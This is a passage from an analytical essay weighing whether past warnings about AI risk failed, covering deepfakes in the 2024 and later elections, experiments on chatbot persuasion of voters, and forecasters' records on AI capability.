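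Simon and his colleagues pointed out that propagandists could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop and often didn't bother. A crude picture can seem more authentic than a polished one, and fact-checkers had more trouble with real images taken out of context than with deepfakes. Most people also get their news from a few mainstream outlets. If 2 of every 100 stories a person reads are false, and AI makes only the false ones 50% more appealing, that person would then read about 3 false stories in 101. AI can help honest journalists too. Based on earlier work co-written by two of them, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance.

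They had a similar answer to the fear that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before generative AI was widely available. They argued that whether people accept such a denial depends mostly on their party and how much they already trust the speaker.

Their argument about tailored messages conflicts with Russell's. AI makes a message easier to write, but the sender still has to reach the right person, who may ignore it. They wrote that studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects that varied with the circumstances, and that language models lacked direct information about individual users. Russell's scheme would supply that information by feeding the model a person's posts, but he offered the senators no evidence that the resulting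 messages would persuade anyone.

The argument about demand is the most convincing of these, though it applies better to a whole campaign than to a single fake. A forged recording released the night before a vote could reach people who never look for misinformation, because ordinary news programmes might report on it before anyone could check it. The average amount of misinformation people read is weak evidence about the effect of a fake like that.

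They also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with strong news media, so they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere. Many 2024 voters lived in countries such as India, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In a separate World Economic Forum survey of business leaders, misinformation ranked first among the threats to India but eleventh among those to Britain.

They also barely addressed the danger that worried Altman most, persuasion by conversation. In a footnote, they mentioned chatbots that might befriend people on social media and then feed them falsehoods, but called this "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it. Their forecast therefore covered this danger much less well than fake articles, images and recordings. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the forecast had held up for the elections themselves.

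## What deepfakes did in the 2024 elections and after

Researchers found AI-made political content in most of the countries that voted in 2024, but few fakes spread widely, and nobody has shown that one changed a national result. People who predicted a flood of deepfakes were wrong about that year. How wrong they were depends on what the researchers missed and on whether companies and regulators prevented other fakes.

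### The counts

The broadest count is in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. It lists 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, about four per country. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one. Candidates and parties were behind a quarter of the incidents, foreign actors were behind a fifth, and almost half had no known source.

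An "incident" here is any political use of generative AI that the media reported, including ordinary campaigning. The panel classed 69 percent as harmful, but IPIE (2025) said this reflected how the media reports portrayed them, and that the effect on any particular election remains hard to measure. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, reports in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* that 38 percent of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

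The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only fakes that went viral. It found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). It called the volume in the United States "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

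In May 2024 the same institute had reported signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That is 17 percent of elections, while IPIE's figure was 80 percent of countries. The two counts cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from their definitions. A candidate's use of AI to translate a speech counts as an incident but not as interference.

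In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined the purpose of every case in a public database kept by WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to read his typed messages to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not punish the real ones.

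Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, a forger could have hired a video editor, Photoshop expert or voice actor to do the same job for no more than a few hundred dollars. Cruder forgeries, often called "cheap fakes", were also far more common than AI-made ones. One project found seven times as many of them in the United States, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1. In India, somebody cut the "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

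Both men had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were judging their own forecast. Their cost estimate of a few hundred dollars is also for a single fake recording. A thousand would be expensive at that price, and much of the worry before 2024 was about volume. They reply that distribution is the bottleneck, since a thousand recordings still need listeners.

Meta's figure is probably the most quotable. Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections. That total includes falsehoods on every subject, so the figure is not AI's share of election misinformation. If a quarter of the falsehoods were political, for instance, AI's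 share of the political ones could be nearly 4 percent, which would still be small.

### What the counts miss

All of these counts depend on somebody noticing a fake and making it public.

| Count | What it includes | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| IPIE | Political uses of AI that the media reported | Anything journalists did not notice |
| Alan Turing Institute, reported by IET | Fakes that went viral | Many small fakes that together reached a lot of people |
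| Knight First Amendment Institute | Cases in WIRED's database | Cases the magazine did not hear about |
| Meta, reported by Clegg | AI content that fact-checkers rated | Other companies' platforms, and posts nobody checked |

Private messages are the largest gap. Fact-checkers can rate a public Facebook post, but even Meta can't read what people send each other on WhatsApp. The Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, notes that a growing number of people get their news from WhatsApp and Telegram. It also points out that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election took years to become clear.

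Sam Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's election research, told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that he sees a higher risk that a fake could affect the result in local races than in national ones. Fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch local races, he said, and voters may be more open-minded about the candidates. Researchers are also least likely to find out if a fake has affected a local result.

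The counts also overrepresent clumsy fakes, because a forgery good enough to fool everybody would not be on any list. But reporters were looking hard for election deepfakes in 2024, so some trivial ones were counted. WIRED's database included a video that turned out to feature a hired actor.

These gaps could hide many small deceptions, including a fake that decided a council seat. They are less likely to hide one that decided a national election, because it would have had to reach a great many voters without any reporter or rival campaign publicizing it.

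### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It included his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

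The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, traced the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how he did it:

1. Kramer wrote the script and put in "malarkey" to get people's attention.
2. An acquaintance produced the voice with software from the company ElevenLabs, for $150.
3. Kramer looked through public campaign filings for a New Hampshire number to show on people's phones. He chose that of a local Democrat who was leading an effort to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot.
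4. A calling company dialled 9,581 numbers, finishing by 7:12 on Sunday evening.

The acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, said the recording took him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

Kramer admitted all this and said he had meant the robocall, the most famous election deepfake of 2024, as a warning about AI. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, quotes him telling the court that it would be "my one good deed this year". The jury acquitted him of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date.

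The FCC fined him $6 million. In a separate lawsuit a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters and banned him from doing it again anywhere in the country. First Amendment Watch's *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls* reports that he refuses to pay either sum.

Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it only works on people who believe the president is calling them personally.

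### The Slovak recording

Many of the warnings about 2024 drew on Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, the best-known case of an election that a deepfake may have decided. Two days before the vote, a recording appeared of a conversation that never took place, in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová.

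Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the recording spread. Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, posted it on Telegram at 12:05. At about 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it got roughly 50,000 views. The police published a warning within an hour. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 p.m. and published their finding shortly before 10 p.m. AFP estimated that the recording had more than 100,000 views in all.

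Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, won the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said the recording "swung" the election. A later paper, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that the recording brought disenchanted voters to the polls, but calls its analysis speculative.

Much of the case rests on Šimečka's lead in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, answer that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, which would have made his support look smaller than it was. The recording also can't explain why the exit polls and the result differed. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and by then the recording was two days old, so any effect it had on their votes came before they were polled.

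The vote margin is also evidence against the theory. Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. Each voter who switched from one party to the other would change the gap by two, so the recording would have needed to convert about 75,000 people. That is three-quarters of its known views, some of which must have come from people who watched it twice or never believed it.

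De Nadal and Jančárik think Fico's victory had deeper causes. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half already believed false stories about election manipulation. But they also caution against dismissing deepfakes. The recording spread partly through Telegram, where nobody can measure its full reach, and well-known politicians shared it. Slovak law also barred the media from discussing election developments in the last two days before the vote, when a rebuttal would have been most useful.

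### Candidates' own fakes, and Romania

In several Asian elections, the heaviest users of AI were the candidates. In *AI-pocalypse Now*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) found that campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI more than those elsewhere, including for audio and video messages from candidates. Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, appeared as a likeable AI-drawn cartoon and won the presidency. The cartoon was hardly a deepfake, since nobody could mistake it for a real recording, but it may have misled people about him more than many deepfakes would have. In India, Kapoor and Narayanan found that people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

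Romania's 2024 presidential election is an important case of covert campaigning on social media. It often appears on lists of elections that AI disrupted, but it is a poor example of what people feared from deepfakes. In December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, had unexpectedly won. The judges mentioned the campaign's undisclosed use of AI and other digital technology. But the intelligence summaries that the president declassified that week described coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and undeclared money, and did not describe a deepfake that misled voters.

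### Did precautions avert the harm?

Companies and regulators did a lot in 2024 to keep deepfakes out of elections, so people who had warned about them could argue that their warnings prevented the harm.

In February 2024 Meta and dozens of other companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to help stop deceptive AI content from interfering with that year's elections. The most impressive figure in the accord's favor is Clegg's report that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading US politicians in the month before the presidential election. But the figure doesn't show how much deception was prevented. Many of the people asking presumably wanted a joke, some would have asked several times, and all of them could try another company's tool. Clegg also doesn't claim that Meta refused the requests because of the accord.

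Platform rules seem to have had some effect where companies enforced them. Doppelganger, a Russian network of fake news sites, targeted Americans that autumn, and Meta said it blocked most of the network's posts before anyone saw them. Russian-linked fake videos about the election appeared on X and Telegram instead. A fake video of Kamala Harris, made as a parody, spread most widely on X after Elon Musk, the platform's owner, reshared it, which rules against anonymous foreign accounts would not have prevented.

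The FCC responded quickly to the Biden call, ruling on 8 February 2024 that an existing law on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices. PolitiFact observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, which is what one would expect if the ruling deterred people. However, the commission based Kramer's fine on a different law, against displaying a false phone number to cheat or harm people, which he would also have broken by using a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. That may be a better deterrent than a fine Kramer ignores, since a phone company can't so easily refuse to pay.

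Fast debunking has a mixed record. Carr and Köhler note that people soon exposed both the Biden call and a set of fake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. In Slovakia, the fact-check appeared about seven hours after the Facebook post, which is quick for a careful investigation but slow given how fast viral videos spread. Correcting a fake can also spread it. The Turing Institute found that three news organisations and a fact-checking group were among the ten accounts that did most to spread a fake video of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

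The precautions probably reduced the number of fakes on some platforms, but there is little evidence that they prevented a large number of others. Forgers could avoid the safeguards by using other AI tools, and cheap fakes needed no AI at all. Stockwell argues more convincingly that deepfakes had little effect because the people who saw them often already agreed with them, and that would have been true with or without an accord.

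### Elections since 2024

More than 100 national elections were due to take place in 2025, but there is less evidence about them. According to CIVICUS, there is no comprehensive data on that year's deepfakes, and news coverage of them declined. That decline makes counts based on news reports unreliable, because they will fall when journalists lose interest even if the number of deepfakes rises.

Researchers' findings suggest that the methods were improving. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes fakes that were harder to debunk, attempts to change results by lowering turnout, and financial scams. Some people also planted false material for chatbots to repeat. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn, but she won by a wide margin.

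Parties were also using AI more openly. In Germany's 2025 election, about 7 percent of Facebook and Instagram posts from the far-right AfD's accounts contained AI-generated material, according to Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that monitors elections. Chatbot errors also mislead voters without anyone intending it. The same group tested chatbots on election questions and found many more errors in languages other than English.

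The United States went into the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 with few legal limits on political deepfakes. In April, the American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that most state laws on them only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. An election specialist told the magazine that platforms should renew the commitments they had made for 2024. In September, a federal judge in Montana found that the state's law on election deepfakes violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

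The midterms are too recent for a count like IPIE's, which came out five months after the end of 2024. If a later count shows a flood of deepfakes, the forecasts of a flood in 2024 will have been about two years early. The April headline already used the word "inundated", but headlines in 2023 used it too.

### Persuasion by conversation

Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he was nervous about chatbots that argue with one voter at a time. Two very large sets of experiments published in 2025 came much closer to testing that fear than a count of fake pictures and recordings can.

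Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. A conversation moved the average participant about ten points on a 100-point scale, compared with about seven for a short written message from the same model. Roughly 40 percent of the effect remained a month later.

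They also tested what makes a model persuasive. Extra training in persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

The finding on tailoring counts against Stuart Russell's warning about personalised disinformation and supports the sceptics' doubts about targeting. But the sceptics had also called persuasion by friendly chatbots "entirely speculative", which looks too dismissive given the size of the other effects.

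Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested whether chatbots could change people's views of real candidates. About two months before the 2024 US election, some 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect that earlier studies had found for video advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (about 1,500 people) and Poland (about 2,100), chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about ten points.

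Most of these people would have voted as before despite their shift on the scale. The larger difficulty is that the researchers recruited participants and asked them to have the conversation, while a campaign would have to find voters willing to spend several minutes debating politics with a machine.

In the earlier example of an election with 5 million voters, 5,001 people switching sides would decide the result. If 1 percent of voters have the conversation and 3 percent of those switch, 1,500 people change sides. If 4 percent have it and the same share switch, 6,000 do, which is enough. Both rates are guesses, but the number of people who have the conversation matters as much as how persuasive it is. That number could also change faster, because many people now talk to chatbots every day without a campaign having to persuade them to.

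Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept in the second International AI Safety Report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. Altman was therefore right to take the capability seriously, but there is no good evidence that anyone used it on a large scale in 2024.

### Verdicts on the four outcomes

Many deepfakes circulated in most countries, as predicted, but Eric Schmidt's stronger forecast that they would swamp the elections in India, the United States and Europe was wrong. The Turing Institute found 27 viral cases across the British, French and European Parliament elections, too few to swamp them, even allowing for the good many it missed.

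The warning that deepfakes would deceive voters was right on a small scale, though nobody has measured the scale well. In one American survey, 48 percent of respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. That figure can't be taken at face value, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and some respondents may have been thinking of real footage. A fake can also influence people who know it is fake. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to have been quite effective at stirring up dislike of the other side.

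There is no evidence that deepfakes changed the result of any national election in 2024. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, finds that reassuring but wants researchers to have better access to platforms' data before anyone becomes complacent. On present evidence, anyone who firmly predicted that deepfakes would change a result was wrong. Critics who count this as a failed prediction by safety experts misdescribe the warnings, because Amodei, Bengio, Russell and Hinton did not make it.

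One warning was that people would stop trusting real evidence, and some did. When Biden announced on television that he was withdrawing from the race, people claimed that the broadcast was fake and pointed to the colour of his skin. But Schmidt's claim that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear" was wrong, since most viewers correctly believed that Biden had withdrawn.

The World Economic Forum warned that false information of every kind, not just deepfakes, "may" disrupt elections in several countries by early 2026. Romania's annulled vote is an example, though it didn't depend on deepfakes. Romania is only one country, but the warning can't be scored as wrong because "may" came without a probability.

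The warnings probably did some of the damage to trust. During the British campaign, people claimed that a parliamentary candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and he received a good deal of abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI and elections for creating the conditions in which such rumours thrive, and Simon and Altay argue that such alarm could lower trust in democracy.

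## What failed warnings show about the people who gave them

The third premise of the argument from failed warnings is that the failures show poor judgement about AI risk. That is true only if the failed warnings are typical of safety experts' predictions and came from the same judgement as their current warnings.

### Four examples are not a record

The same four examples probably keep coming up because people best remember warnings that were well publicized and later looked silly. Four failures would be damning out of five predictions but not out of two hundred. Nobody has counted the warnings that safety experts have given, so their failure rate is unknown.

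Around the end of 2024, a writer who supports AI safety looked for more failed warnings. The writer had collected accusations of crying wolf from a Forbes opinion piece, Substack, Twitter and Kevin Roose, but none of the accusers cited a failed prediction. So the writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and nobody sent one that qualified.

The writer admitted that the search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and a disproportionate share of the writer's followers already worried about AI. The search also covered only failed predictions of catastrophe, so it would have excluded Eric Schmidt's forecast that the 2024 elections would be a mess. It would also have missed mistakes about fake news, spam and novices in laboratories, and most of the clear failures were about harms of that size.

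The replies exposed some real errors, mainly in proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a common measure of a model's size. It thought these models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers would have to accept outside audits and pause or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already let anyone download a model above the lower limit. By 2024 the largest training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 500 times the lower limit.

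The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction, but it set the limit far too low. The writer counted it as a mistake that makes safety advocates look like the boy who cried wolf.

Another reply accused StopAI, a civil resistance group, of having claimed that every model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked a sudden takeover and human extinction. According to the reply, the group demanded that developers delete all these models and later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this but found it believable, and thought it the clearest case of crying wolf. If StopAI did make the claim, it looks very poor now that models trained with hundreds of times as many operations have caused no takeover. The writer asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

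Older panics about technology have a selection problem too. Sarah Guo claimed that people once thought trains or electricity would end the world, but the writer searched for anyone who had thought so and found nobody. Some Victorian doctors believed that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a series of fatal accidents. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he expected it to create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists agreed almost unanimously that he was wrong. There is no such agreement that fears about AI are wrong, since many leading researchers share them.

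The writer also thinks it will be fair to say that safety advocates cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, by about the start of 2035.

### Questions written in advance

Forecasting tournaments give a better record than remembered examples because the organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers, so neither side can pick its favourite cases afterwards.

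The largest tournament on threats to humanity took place in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
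|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

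Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four questions measure the same surge in the abilities of language models, so the combined evidence is much closer to a single one of these likelihood ratios than to the product of all four, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

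The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and they had considered a score as high as the actual MATH result very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

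AI researchers have also changed their long-range estimates substantially. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. The same survey a year earlier had given 2060.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress, even when the forecasters knew about the earlier errors. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, joined a forecasting panel that August. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had reached 40 percent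 by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Only 23 percent of the panel's experts had thought AI would master the test by the end of 2030.

In spring 2026, the panel made a similar mistake about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80 percent success, where length is the time a human expert would need. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the figure to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

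The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel put the chance that AI would at least substantially help to solve one by 2040 at 60 percent. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

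On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem on the list. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians had checked with several programs by the next day.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. But forecasters overestimated about fivefold how many novices with AI would finish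 the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial.

Forecasters expected AI to be able to answer such questions at least five years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated what novices could do with the answers. The survey of 46 experts shows how much the risk depends on what novices can do. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. AI did so almost at once, but the trial later found that novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than those without it.

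Few of these forecasters are safety experts in the sense used here, so their mistakes don't excuse anyone else's. But their mistakes matter for premise 3, because "poor judgement" implies that other people judged better, and the obvious people to compare safety experts with have also been badly wrong about AI.

### Early about capability, earlier still about harm

Daniel Kokotajlo has probably left the most detailed record of anyone who warns about AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". He had expected text predictors to become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents that work in teams. He was also about right on the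 size of the largest training run of 2024. When he was wrong about technology, he sometimes expected progress too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, while he had expected it in 2025.

Kokotajlo's predictions about society did much worse. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists the main ones that failed, which were a big surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological blocs, and AI that shifted people's political views. Kokotajlo concedes that propaganda grew less than he had feared and says he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. But chatbots have since done well at persuading people in experiments, so his prediction about persuasion may turn out to have been premature rather than wrong.

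Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, something the scenario placed a year away takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, and Todd's range of 70 to 90 percent also comes from their blog. By comparison, the AI researchers' December 2024 forecast for the mathematics problem was about 28 years too late.

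There are worse misses on capability. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged that only one, the mathematics Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four failures were all too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025.
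- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The Ledger tracks the "loudest" public predictions, which favors bold ones, and five is a tiny sample. Musk, Altman and Amodei also run companies that benefit when people expect a lot from AI. Still, Hinton and Amodei are safety experts, and both overestimated how quickly AI would take over a particular kind of work. Todd thinks company leaders have been only a little too optimistic. He estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

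This evidence suggests that people who warn about AI have tended to predict capabilities somewhat too early, while most other forecasters have predicted them too late, sometimes by decades. The people giving warnings have been early by much more when predicting harm. Jack Clark conceded this about GPT-2, and the deepfake forecasts and Kokotajlo's forecast of a propaganda surge failed in much the same way. Those three failures shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence, because all three predictions relied on the assumption that making lies easier to produce would help them reach and persuade many more people.

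Four obstacles explain much of the gap between what AI can do and the harm that people do with it:

- Cost: in 2019, copying GPT-2 was too expensive for most spammers.
- Ease of use: hardly anyone misused language models until companies put them into simple products.
- Motive: very few people want to start an epidemic, however good their tools are.
- Defences: platforms remove networks of fake accounts, companies block dangerous questions, and most readers ignore messages from strangers.

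Suppose a model can certainly help with a crime, but the attacker must also get past each of these four obstacles, with a 50 percent chance each time. The crime then happens about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), and a forecaster who considers only the model's capability will expect sixteen times as much harm as there is. Some obstacles also weaken over the years, as prices fall and products become easier to use, so the harm may only be delayed. That fits the "premature" verdict on most of OpenAI's 2019 list.

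Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Companies publish their models' test scores within days, whereas propagandists and criminals hide what they do. Some harm therefore goes unrecorded, but probably not enough to make Kokotajlo's prediction of a surge in propaganda correct.

Nardo, who shares many of the warners' concerns, thinks they predicted AI capability well because it follows a fairly steady trend, which they were willing to extend even when the result sounded like science fiction. Politics and culture don't follow such trends. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo expects political and cultural questions to matter more from now on, including whether Washington and Beijing negotiate and how voters react to job losses. If so, the warners'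 good record on capability will be a weaker guide to the accuracy of their next predictions.

### The sceptics' misses

If failed predictions show poor judgement, they should count against sceptics too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems as well as Navier–Stokes, and it solved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

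Schmidt also forecast that deepfakes would swamp the 2024 elections. He was wrong, but it would have been a mistake to ignore his forecast about mathematics for that reason. One case proves little, but Schmidt was too alarmed about how the technology would affect society and right about what it would be able to do.

Marcus also drafted an essay in the summer of 2025 that listed what language models could not do, and he later published a long passage from it. He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which they acted autonomously. He saw no evidence that they could compete with human scientists and technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". The list was a poor guide to the next eighteen months. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and by the end of the year AI was proving theorems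 that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

Marcus's most explicit forecast is still open, however. He wrote that it "beggars belief" to expect solutions to all the weaknesses on his list within 24 to 36 months. These include false statements, weak reasoning about causes and poor judgement of how likely a model's own beliefs are to be true. The 36 months end in the summer of 2028, and he will be right if even one of the weaknesses remains. Calling the forecast a failure in 2026 would repeat the mistake critics made with the pause letter.

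None of this does much to vindicate the people who warn about AI. A sceptic who underestimated what AI could do may still be right that people will keep it under control. But some sceptics dismissed the danger mainly because they thought AI was too limited, and they have lost that reason for confidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this directly in the 2022 tournament by comparing each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their beliefs about existential risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who forecast the near future well were about as worried about humanity's survival as people who forecast it badly. That counts against premise 3, and equally against warners who cite their correct forecasts about AI capabilities as a reason to believe them about extinction.

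This was not a very sensitive test. Only 38 questions had answers, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so simply predicting "no change" did better than most individuals. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was also small, which makes any link between skill and belief hard to detect. The institute says only that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence "so far", and the next batch of questions will settle in 2030.

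Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a very large outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.18 percent among the 15 who best predicted the results of Active Site's trial, compared with 0.3 percent among all the forecasters. Individual estimates varied so widely within both groups that the difference means little.

### From misuse to loss of control

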